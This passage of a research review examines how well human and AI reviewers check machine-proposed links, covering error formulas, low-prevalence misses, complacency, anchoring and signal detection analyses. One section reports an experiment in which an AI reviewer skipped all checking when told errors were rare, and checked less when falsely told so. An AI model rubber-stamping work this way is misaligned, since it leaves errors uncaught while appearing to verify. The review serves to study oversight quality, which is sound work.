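| ALIN, 2018 | 1,448 | 0.756 | 0.902 | 0.854 | 0.815 | 0.770 |
| ALIN, 2025 | 746 | 0.913 | 0.932 | 0.909 | 0.887 | 0.865 |

(The ServOMBI figure at 10% follows from the published precision and recall. The printed F-measure repeats the 20% value and appears to be a misprint.)

LogMap's pattern held up, with a slight benefit left at a 20% error rate and none at 30%. For other programs, the error rate at which the benefit disappears ranges from below 10% to above 30%. Li and colleagues cite 20% as the level up to which validation helps, but add that the exact figure depends on the program and how it uses the answers. The 20% figure should therefore not serve as a general allowance for reviewer error.

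Much of the variation comes from how accurate the program is without help. A user improves the results only if they make errors less often than the program would on the same links. AML's published precision and recall imply that it got roughly 40 to 50 of the 240 links wrong by itself, or 17% to 21%. That fits the table, where a user with a 10% error rate improves AML's results and one with a 20% error rate makes them slightly worse.

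ALIN's results over time also show that a simulated reviewer with the same error rate can go from helpful to harmful as the system's proposals improve. In 2018, ALIN was weak enough alone that even a user with 30% error improved it. By 2022, its score without a user had risen to 0.835, and OAEI (2022) found that the benefit disappeared at 30% error. In 2025, it scored 0.913 alone, and 10% error was enough to cancel the gain.

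ServOMBI comes closest to the simple review in the formulas, because the user reviews every link it finds. Of its 1,128 links, 955 were true, a precision of 85%. Li and colleagues calculate that accepting them all would give an F-measure of 0.72, slightly better than the result when 10% of the user's answers are wrong. By the break-even condition, that user's review should still reduce the number of errors, since 85% is below 90%. The user would make about 113 wrong decisions, whereas accepting everything would let in 173 false links. F-measure still favours accepting everything because it doesn't weigh errors equally. At this level, losing a true link lowers it about 1.8 times as much as removing a false link raises it. Choosing F-measure as the score therefore also sets a value of k, probably unintentionally.

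The simulations also show that a fairly accurate reviewer can produce an inaccurate set of accepted links when most proposals are false. On a set of small ontologies about organising conferences, most of the links that ALIN showed its simulated user in 2025 were false, so most of the user's mistakes were accepting false links. The user was right 90% of the time, but only 56% of the accepted links were true. The precision formula gives this result when p is about 0.12.

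### Why generalising from answers magnifies mistakes

Reviewers' time is scarce, so some programs use one answer to settle several links. *User validation in ontology alignment*, a conference paper by Dragisic, Ivanova and colleagues, calls such techniques *feedback propagation*. Li and colleagues later extended the paper.

LogMap has an optional rule of this kind. Suppose "Ethmoid" in one ontology has two candidate matches in the other, "Ethmoid bone" and "Ethmoid artery". If the user accepts the bone, LogMap rejects the artery without asking, and if the user rejects the bone, it accepts the artery. Wrongly rejecting the bone thus produces two errors, a missing link and a false one. In the 2012 tests, the rule cut the number of questions for one ontology pair from 852 to 585, but F-measure fell from 0.88 to 0.86 even though the simulated user made no mistakes.

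A wrong acceptance can also cause further errors. LogMap treats links the user has accepted as fixed and deletes any others that logically contradict them, including correct links it had matched with high confidence.

To find out whether mistakes spread in this way, the OAEI organisers score each program a second time, treating the user's answers as the truth. If each wrong answer affects only its own link, this second score stays level as the error rate rises, which Li and colleagues call a *linear* effect. If the score falls, the wrong answers have led the program to make mistakes about other links, and the effect is *supralinear*.

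AML applies each user answer only to the link under review. In 2018, its second score was 0.956 with a perfect user and 0.958 when 30% of the answers were wrong. LogMap's 2025 score on the same measure fell from 0.912 with a perfect user to 0.814 with 30% wrong answers.

JarvisOM is the extreme case. It trains three classifiers, asks the user about pairs on which the classifiers disagree, and applies what they have learned to the whole task. Seven answers raised its F-measure on anatomy from 0.169 to 0.755. Those seven links make up only about 0.5% of the final result, so each answer influences hundreds of decisions. At a 30% error rate, about two of the seven answers are wrong and the score drops by 26 points to 0.493, which is still far above the 0.169 it gets without a user. The OAEI results for 2015 show no such spread of errors on the conference ontologies, because seven answers there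 cover about half of the links and leave less to infer.

A program that generalises thus needs fewer answers, but they must be more reliable. If it needs seven answers rather than a thousand, it would be worth paying an expert instead of a clerk to think about each link.

Some programs also limit the damage from user errors. ServOMBI ends with a procedure that pairs up concepts and drops rival links. At a 30% error rate, the user's answers alone would have given a precision of about 93%, but the final result had 98.6%. The procedure could not restore the true links the user had rejected, and recall fell from 61.7% to 42.8%.

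### How real reviewers depart from the model

The simulated user is equally likely to err on every link. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since some links are harder than others. Real mistakes also come in groups. A reviewer who misunderstands one anatomical term may get every link to it wrong, and twins' records can mislead the program and both clerks. A second opinion therefore removes fewer errors than it would if mistakes were independent.

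The formulas are correct for a single review of a queue on which a and b have been measured, but applying the same rates to a different queue can give wrong results. Suppose a queue has 900 true links and 100 false ones. Half of the false links are easy to spot, with b = 0.05, and half are hard, with b = 0.55, so b averages 0.30. Review cuts the errors from 100 to 75. The developers then improve the program so that it no longer proposes the 50 easy false links. With b still at 0.30, the formula predicts 60 errors after review. But only the hard false links are left, so b is now 0.55 and review leaves 72.5 errors, compared with 50 without review. The break-even has dropped from 0.93 to 0.90, although the reviewer has not changed. If people also become less watchful when false links are rare, b rises further.

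The simulated user is also as likely to reject a true link as to accept a false one, which may not be true of real reviewers. In *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment*, the best model overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved results about as much as a simulated user with 20% error. Yet over nine tasks its *a* ranged from 0.48 to 0.95 and its *b* from 0.12 to 0.41. On the task with the lowest *a*, it rejected more than half of the true links it reviewed. Precision rose from 0.796 to 0.854, but recall fell from 0.641 to 0.585 and F-measure ended up lower than without the review, a loss that could not have been predicted from an overall error rate of 20%.

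Both rates depend on what the reviewer can see. Rewording the question and including synonyms and broader categories changed how well the language models judged the links. Dragisic and colleagues cite a study in which non-experts with enough context were nearly as accurate as experts, though they expect this to vary by field. A team that redesigns its review screen therefore has to measure a and b again.

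Finally, a and b depend on who decides which links are correct. Reference answers in ontology matching usually record the consensus of a panel. Li and colleagues distinguish mistakes from cases where a competent user knowingly disagrees with the panel, which can happen because two concepts from different ontologies are seldom equivalent in every respect. A measured error rate includes both, so it can overstate how often a knowledgeable reviewer makes mistakes.

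## Why reviewers approve without examining

Reviewers can start approving links without examining them when false links are rare, their attention fades, rejecting a link takes more work than accepting it, or the queue leaves them only seconds per link.

### False links are rare

Airport screeners and radiologists look for things that are rarely there. In laboratory versions of this task, people view a long series of images and say whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a bag. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

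Later researchers found the same effect with mammograms, luggage scans and driving hazards. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too.

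In link review, the rare target is a false link, and a reviewer who misses one accepts it. The most similar laboratory task is judging whether two photographs show the same person. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which participants missed 25% of mismatched pairs when half of the pairs were mismatched, and nearly 50% when 10% were.

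Participants might miss rare targets because they get worse at telling targets from non-targets, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, the ability to tell them apart is *sensitivity* and the amount of evidence demanded is the *criterion*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion moved by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "no target", a very large effect. Sensitivity did not reliably change.

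When a reviewer of links becomes more lenient, both *a* and *b* rise. If the program improves until 950 of its 1,000 links are true, the clerk with *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.30 makes about 62 errors. If the clerk then becomes lenient enough to raise *b* to 0.50, with no loss of sensitivity, the standard model puts *a* at about 0.985. The clerk now rejects about 14 true links and accepts 25 false ones, up from 15, for a total of about 39 errors. Leniency is therefore a sensible response when the program rarely errs, if all the clerk's errors count equally. But if merging two patients is five times as bad as splitting one, the extra false links raise the weighted total from 122.5 to about 139.

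People also give up sooner when targets are rare. The leading account of this kind of search has a second threshold, which sets how long a person looks before answering "no target". Lowering this threshold comes closer to rubber-stamping, because the person stops before seeing all the evidence.

Laboratory experiments may overstate the problem for real review queues. In many of them, participants learn after every image whether they were right, which a clerk seldom does. Caruso and colleagues found a much larger shift in criterion with such feedback than without it. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead become more willing to assign cases to the rare category. A clerk who did the same would reject doubtful true links. Small studies also tended to report larger effects, which may be a sign of publication bias.

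Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, tested face matching without feedback. Their 78 participants saw an AI system's prediction beside each pair, and mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of a block. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the blocks, although participants leaned towards answering "match" when mismatches were rare. The test could easily have missed an effect on the detection of mismatches, because each block had only 40 pairs. The 10% block therefore contained four mismatches and the 5% block two, and the AI's prediction was wrong for one mismatch in each.

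Some kinds of false link can be very rare even in a queue that puts the most uncertain pairs first, where false links are common overall. In an airport-security game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A clerk who rejects many ordinary false pairs may likewise miss the one pair in a thousand that joins the records of twins.

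### Attention fades

People who oversee a reliable machine tend to monitor it less closely, which researchers call *automation complacency*. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an experiment in which participants watched for failures in an automated system whose reliability stayed constant for some and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting failures. This happened only when they had other tasks at the same time. When monitoring was the only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability varied.

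By this account, a clerk who reviews patient pairs between telephone calls is at greater risk than one who does nothing else. In a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey similarly found complacency when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They link complacency to *automation bias*, in which people rely too much on automated suggestions and either follow wrong advice or miss what the system did not flag. They judge that training and instructions cannot prevent this bias, whereas Gil de Avalle and colleagues cite a finding that training can help people catch wrong output.

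People's attention can also wander during a single task if it is dull enough. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search 1,420 displays each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the displays, a prompt asked whether the participant had just been thinking about the search or something else.

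People whose minds had wandered missed more targets. On displays that contained a target, minds wandered more in the group that rarely saw targets. The statistical models that best predicted misses included mind wandering and left out rarity. Dewis and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to mind wandering, because the margins between models were small and two decades of earlier work point to a direct effect of rarity. They also varied only how often targets appeared, so they can't rule out that something else made people both inattentive and inaccurate.

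Mind wandering harms review differently from leniency. Participants who were thinking of something else also reported more targets that weren't there. A distracted clerk would therefore accept more false links and reject more true ones.

*Understanding face matching* reports that accuracy on mismatched pairs can fall over a long session while accuracy on matched pairs stays largely stable. A link reviewer who tired in the same way would approve more false links, and a supervisor who checked only the reviewer's decisions on true links would see little change.

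### Rejecting takes more work than accepting

On many review screens, accepting a link takes one click, while rejecting it means giving a reason or finding the right answer. Survey researchers have long known that people learn which answers bring follow-up questions and give those answers less often.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether reviewers do the same. They recruited 2,784 online workers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted for one year and one "scope". Scope 1 covers emissions from a company's own operations, scope 2 covers those from the electricity it buys, and scope 3 covers those from the rest of its value chain. Participants marked each value correct or incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves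 so that they could choose the errors.

The experiment had a 2 × 2 × 2 design, meaning that it varied three conditions independently and assigned participants at random to one of the eight combinations:

- Participants who marked a value as incorrect either had to type in the right one or did not.
- The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong.
- Participants either could earn a bonus or could not. It was £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, for the most accurate 10%.

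The researchers scored the remaining seven tables, which were the same for everyone. Four had wrong suggestions and three had correct ones.

Participants who had to supply the right value marked fewer suggestions as incorrect. The paper's abstract reports that the requirement reduced engagement and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but omits that these participants also wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, 68% against 66%, though the requirement had no significant effect on accuracy in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes and time spent. In link review terms, the extra work raised both *a* and *b*, as rarity does.

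Laziness would explain both changes, but so would the search for a correction. A participant who has to type the right figure must first look for one, and failing to find it may show that the suggestion was correct. More than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. In a queue of mostly true links, avoiding wrongful rejections matters more, so the same requirement might reduce the total number of errors. A hospital worried about wrongly merged records might still not want it. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggestions and another supply the corrections, so that accepting and rejecting take equal effort.

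The other two conditions had no clear effect. Participants who began with three wrong suggestions were no better at catching later errors than those who began with three correct ones. The bonus didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because it was small and only 10% of participants would receive it, or because people were already doing their best. Ten tables may be too few for fatigue to show.

Attitudes made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. This held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. But they could not assign scepticism at random, so some other trait may explain the results, and they had no attitude scores for the other 1,554 participants.

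The type of error mattered most in whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that could be spotted only with the definitions in the instructions, even though these were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct suggestion for the company BlackBerry that depended on the difference between two ways of calculating scope 2 emissions.

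Anyone who accepted suggestions blindly would have accepted the wrong digits too, so at most 18% of decisions on those were blind. If blind acceptance was about as common on the other tables, most of the 69% who accepted an error of definition had looked at the table and misjudged it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that extra effort changes what reviewers decide, but it does not show that most of them stopped checking.

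### Volume leaves seconds per item

Participants in that experiment spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the seven scored tables. At that pace, 1,000 tables would take more than 13 hours. The hospital's clerk has eight hours to review 1,000 patient pairs, or 29 seconds for each. If the program is set to propose 5,000 pairs, the clerk has less than six seconds for each, hardly enough to read two names, birth dates and addresses, let alone open the record of previous addresses.

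Under such pressure, people skip part of the check. *Understanding face matching* reports that time pressure selectively reduces accuracy on mismatches. Hurried reviewers therefore tend to accept false pairs, because two faces or records can look alike at a glance and the evidence against a match is often a detail.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, shows how detection depends on the amount of checking. The reviewer in this test was itself an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked another model's drafts against companies' financial statements. It could look up one line of a statement at a time, and nine lookups covered every line. Each row of the table rests on 25 drafts that contained an error:

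| Lookups allowed | Errors caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

The first lookup caught far more than a ninth of the errors, so a brief check is much better than none. But with a third of the full effort, the language model still missed about half of the errors. A language model does not get bored or tired over a long shift, so the result isolates the effect of limited checking. Fatigue would add to that effect in a human reviewer.

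Even motivated reviewers can run short of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which argues for limiting how much AI output reaches reviewers, points out that motivated supervisors still have limited capacity. It adds that better accuracy may make each item easier to judge, but the work of acting on accepted items grows with their number, however accurate the system is. If the same clerk also has to merge every accepted pair of records, a more accurate program doesn't remove that work.

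### Why a better program can get a weaker check

A more accurate program makes false links rarer and gives people less reason to watch it, so each remaining false link has a better chance of getting through. Whether more of them get through in total is another matter. Here are the human results again, scaled to 1,000 items:

| Task | Targets or mismatches per 1,000 | Share missed | Number missed |
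|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search, 50% targets | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| Visual search, 1% targets | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Face matching, 50% mismatches | 500 | 25% | 125 |
| Face matching, 10% mismatches | 100 | about 50% | about 50 |

In both tasks, people missed a larger share of the errors but fewer errors in total, because there were fewer to find. Their weaker checking offset part of that gain, and it would take a sharper drop in vigilance to offset all of it.

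The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* cut its effort sharply when errors became rare. In 120 reviews, the researchers told it truthfully how often the drafts were wrong, and in 96% of those reviews it looked up either all nine lines or none. It switched from all to none between error rates of 5% and 2%. Given 1,000 drafts with a 5% error rate, a reviewer that behaved this way would check everything and catch all 50 errors. At 2%, it would check nothing and miss all 20, so the better drafts would have more errors left after review.

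In a further test, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but the researchers told the reviewer that the figure was 3%. It made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when it knew the true figure. It corrected the error in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed one. Its misses came entirely from checking less, a clear case of rubber-stamping caused by trust. No comparable test has shown whether people reduce their checking as abruptly.

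Skipping the check can even be reasonable. Suppose a check takes 30 seconds and catches 70% of false links, and each false link it misses takes an hour to repair. Checking 1,000 links then takes about 8.3 hours. If 50 of the links are false, the check catches 35 and saves 35 hours of repairs. If only 10 are false, it catches 7 and saves 7 hours, so the hospital loses time overall. The clerk may well stop checking even when it would still save the hospital time, because someone else usually does the repairs.

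This calculation may also explain why, in an analysis by Bastani and Cachon cited in *Flow-by-Flow*, the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes studies in which people engaged more with AI output when verifying it took less effort or when they were more aware of what an error would cost. Mixing proposals with known answers (seeded items) into the queue also gives reviewers something to find.

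### What recorded approval rates and review times can show

Surveys of working systems usually record whether a person is in the loop, which is much easier to establish than how carefully that person checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI systems in 26 fields, in which 74% of the systems relied mainly on human evaluation. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that practitioners already report large volumes of code passing through human approval, but that these volumes do not show how deeply anyone reviewed the code, how many defects escaped or whether approval changed any decision.

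An approval rate is more informative, although a high rate can mean either that reviewers approved without examining or that the proposals were good. The experts who reviewed sustainability triples for SSKG Hub removed about a third of them, so they did not approve everything, but this figure doesn't show whether they kept the right ones.

When *p* is known, the acceptance rate also sets a lower limit on *b*. A reviewer who accepts a share A of all proposals must have accepted at least this share of the false ones:

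minimum b = (A − p) / (1 − p)

If 90% of the links in a large queue are correct (*p* = 0.90), a reviewer who approves 97% of the queue has accepted at least 70% of the false links. If 97% are correct (*p* = 0.97), a reviewer with the same approval rate could have made no mistakes.

Comparing reviewers' approval rates is useful even when nobody knows *p*. If the system distributes links at random, all reviewers get about the same mix over time, so when one clerk approves 99% and the others about 85%, the difference must come from how they review. It does not show who is right, but a supervisor can use it to decide whose decisions to examine first. An approval rate that rises with the daily workload, while the program and its settings stay the same, is a similar warning.

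If reading the evidence for a pair takes at least ten seconds, a clerk with a review time of two seconds has not read it all. A long review time is only weak evidence that the clerk read carefully, because they may have left the screen open during a telephone call. In the letter-search experiment by Dewis and colleagues, people took slightly longer over displays without a target when their minds were wandering.

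The times Beck and colleagues recorded are similarly hard to interpret. Participants took an average of 55 seconds per table whether they judged it correctly or not, and almost exactly as long over correct suggestions as over wrong ones. In the regression, people who spent more time overall were more accurate, but the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. The average time per table also fell from 71 seconds on the first three tables to 48 on the rest. That drop could equally reflect fading attention, practice or, because the same three tables always came first, a difference in difficulty.

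Even a log of completed checks can be misleading. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident in their reviews but missed defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault.

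## How seeing the proposal changes the judgement

A reviewer can study all the evidence and still get a link wrong. Sometimes the reviewer lacks the knowledge to judge it, as with the emissions figures that only a reader of the official definitions could fault. Seeing the proposal can also cause the error. A clerk who sees the two Marsh records under the heading "proposed match" may judge them differently from a clerk who sees them without it, even if both compare every field.

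This is a case of *anchoring*, in which a value or answer seen first pulls a later judgement towards it. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman coined the term in 1974, when they showed that an irrelevant number could shift people's numerical estimates. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) cites later work that found the effect in many kinds of decision and among experts, though experts were less prone to it.

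### Correcting a parser's links

Berzak and colleagues tested anchoring on links very similar to proposed links, those made by a *parser*, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on. In "you need help", both "you" and "help" depend on "need". Researchers often make reference answers for parsers by having people correct a parser's output, which is faster than writing the answers from scratch.

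Five students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, all with months of practice, worked on 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student marked the links from scratch and a second reviewed them. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and a fourth corrected the output of a parser called RBG. The tasks were assigned at random, and the students checking existing links did not know whether a person or a program had produced them. To approve a word's links, they had to delete a mark beside the word, so they could not approve links by doing nothing.

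This gave three sets of reference answers for the same sentences. The table shows the share of words each parser linked correctly according to each set.

| Reference answers | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Marked from scratch, then reviewed | 87.3% | 87.2% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 91.9% | 89.2% |
| Corrected RBG output | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The two parsers score equally well against reference answers that people made from scratch, but each beats the other when the reference is its own corrected output. The students who corrected Turbo's output changed 8.1% of its links, whereas the answers made from scratch differ from Turbo on 12.7%. Each parser also scores higher against the other's corrected output than against the answers made from scratch, because the two parsers often propose the same link and the students tended to leave it unchanged.

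Some of the links they left unchanged may have been right, and the students who worked from scratch may have been wrong. To check, the fifth student ranked the competing answers for each sentence without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the link made from scratch in 64% of its 444 disagreements with the corrected Turbo output and 61% of its 435 disagreements with the corrected RBG output. Correcting a parser's output therefore gave worse links on the whole.

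Most of the damage came from links that only one parser had proposed. When a student had approved such a link and it differed from the set made from scratch, the judges preferred the set made from scratch 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% for links that both parsers had proposed.

Seeing a language model's suggestions also makes reviewers more likely to agree with it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 online workers label quotations from community conversations by theme, with five people labelling each quotation. Among workers who saw no suggestions, majorities chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, had picked for the same quotations. Among workers who saw GPT-4's labels as suggestions, majorities chose 81% to 87% of them.

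These workers do not seem to have rubber-stamped the suggestions. They spent 66 to 79 seconds on each quotation, compared with 54 without suggestions, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They also failed attention checks no more often. But highlighting GPT-4's labels on the screen beforehand raised the share that all five workers endorsed from 8% to 38%.

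Themes in a conversation are partly a matter of opinion, so reviewers who move towards the model's answer are not always wrong, but its influence still changed the results. By majority vote, unaided reviewers found 4 quotations in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, while reviewers who read GPT-4's suggestions found 19. GPT-4's F-measure rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when Schroeder and colleagues scored it against labels from people who had seen its answers. The same problem would arise with "related to" links in a knowledge graph, where reviewers often have no firm definition to apply.

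### Sensitivity and criterion

An anchored reviewer could be worse at telling true links from false ones, or could be just as good but demand less evidence before accepting a link. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two effects. It assumes that each pair of records gives the reviewer an impression of similarity, and that the reviewer accepts the pair if this impression is stronger than a personal cut-off. It also assumes that the impressions from true pairs and from false pairs follow bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for true pairs.

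An accepted true link is called a *hit* and an accepted false link a *false alarm*. The hit rate is therefore *a*, the false-alarm rate is *b*, and

d′ = z(a) − z(b)

c = −½ × (z(a) + z(b))

Here z(x) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability x, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the two curves, and a reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. It is positive when the reviewer demands a lot of evidence before saying yes and negative when the reviewer says yes readily.

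For the clerk with a = 0.95 and b = 0.30, z(a) is 1.645 and z(b) is −0.524. That gives d′ = 2.17 and c = −0.56, so this clerk is fairly good at telling correct pairs from incorrect ones and leans towards accepting pairs.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) used these measures to study how a machine's answer affects a person's. They asked 376 volunteers to judge whether each of 12 pairs of photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", that supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels gave no information about the correct answer.

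| Label shown | a | b | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 0.72 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 0.66 | 0.17 | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Volunteers accepted more pairs, both matching and non-matching, under the label "same person" than under "different people", so the labels moved their criterion. The differences in d′, which measures how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones, were within the margin of error. If labels drew attention away from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested, d′ should have fallen. The gap between "same person" and no label was also within the margin of error, so the firm result is the difference between the two labels.

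Whether the label came from a computer or a person made no difference, even though the volunteers expressed more distrust of people. Of those asked about other people, 18% said they did not trust them to identify someone, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. The label's influence may be stronger when the evidence is poor. Mueller and colleagues cite a replication in which it grew when the nose and mouth of each face were covered.

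Leaning towards a label is reasonable if the label is usually right. In a queue where 80% of the proposals are true, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.39 would make the fewest errors at a criterion of about −1.0, and would then accept 62% of the false links. By that standard, all three groups in the table were too strict. But these volunteers leaned towards labels that carried no information, which suggests that people do not adjust how far they lean to how informative the label is.

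### The same accuracy with different mistakes

A change in the criterion can leave the total number of errors the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such changes. Their 290 participants, recruited online in the United Kingdom, judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some of the words were misleading clues. The AI help came from stored GPT-4 answers, chosen so that 70% were right.

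One group had no help. Three groups saw the AI's yes-or-no recommendation, one by itself, one with an explanation and signs of uncertainty, and one with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation, a design that Benk and Miller call *hypothesis-driven*. Everyone did ten practice trials with feedback and ten test trials without it.

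| Help | Criterion compared with no help |
|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring alternatives | −0.21 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. All three groups that saw a recommendation became more willing to say yes, and the shift was largest in the group that also saw an explanation, which designers often add to help people catch mistakes. The recommendation-only and explanation groups also lowered their criterion between practice and test. The hypothesis-driven group kept roughly the same standard of evidence as people without help, but took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for the recommendation-only group.

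A shift of this size matters for links. The clerk with d′ = 2.17 and c = −0.56 accepts 60 of the 200 false patient pairs and rejects 40 of the 800 true ones. Lowering c by 0.19, with d′ unchanged, gives *a* = 0.967 and *b* = 0.369, so the clerk now accepts about 74 false pairs and rejects about 27 true ones. The total is still about 100 errors, so a supervisor who tracked only accuracy would not notice the change. But if merging two patients is five times as bad as splitting one, the weighted error total rises from 340 to about 396.

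In this experiment the shift was not clearly harmful. The participants' baseline criterion was very strict (1.16), so the recommendations moved them closer to neutral. With 20 trials per person, a modest difference in accuracy could have gone unnoticed.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling when a theme was present, but their criterion was no different. All of them were members of the public, so "expert" here means someone who knew more about this sort of puzzle. The finding also concerns the criterion in general rather than how far a recommendation shifts it. A direct test would compare that shift between the two groups, preferably using people who make such decisions for a living.

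### When specialists reconsider

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, 25 of them pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue image. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumour cells.

Each expert first judged 20 images without AI help. At least two weeks later, they judged the same 20 with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a real cell detector, very accurate on about half of the images and noticeably wrong on the rest.

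The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one.

Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes of mind using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one common sequencing method. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 aided judgements, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. The switch corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 cases and overturned a correct one in the other 38.

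The researchers report the 38 as 7% of all 560 aided judgements, in line with the 6% to 11% that a review found in other medical fields. In many of the 560, the pathologist's first answer was already wrong or the AI gave no bad advice, so the rate among judgements at risk must be higher. However, no group repeated the task without the AI. Pathologists' estimates of tumour cells vary a great deal, so some of the 38 and some of the 29 might have crossed the line on a second look even without it.

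In a statistical model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. An expert who first said 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically settle near 30%. That crosses the 25% threshold, so a partial shift in an estimate can reverse a yes-or-no decision. The same can happen to a clerk who has to turn a general sense of similarity into "accept" or "reject".

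The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference probably overstates how well they could do this, because the first group includes cases where the expert's first estimate was far off. In those cases, a second attempt without any advice would often have come closer to the truth, and so to the AI's estimate.

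Bad advice overturned correct judgements no more often under time pressure: it did so in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. The final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 points under time pressure and 19 without it, but this difference may be due to chance because each group had only 19 cases and their errors varied widely. There is better evidence that hurried experts relied more on the AI. The weight they gave its advice rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and a separate measure of reliance rose significantly.

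More experienced experts relied on the AI somewhat less, as did those who had been more confident in their first estimates. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. The effect of experience differs from Benk and Miller's experiment, where knowledge of the puzzles made no difference to the criterion. The two results are compatible because the first concerns how far people move towards a particular piece of advice, and the second concerns how much evidence they generally demand.

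Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found much the same with untrained people. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, judged each pair, saw a simulated recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

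Accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% with the system's help, and rose most when the faces had been visible for only two seconds. When the system was wrong, accuracy fell. The relative drop was 44% after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten, but these differences were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

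People's confidence in their first judgement strongly affected how often they switched to the system's answer. The table shows switches at each confidence level as a share of all first judgements, including those that already agreed with the system.

| Confidence in first judgement | Switched when the system was right | Switched when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
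| Definitely | 6.7% | 6.7% |

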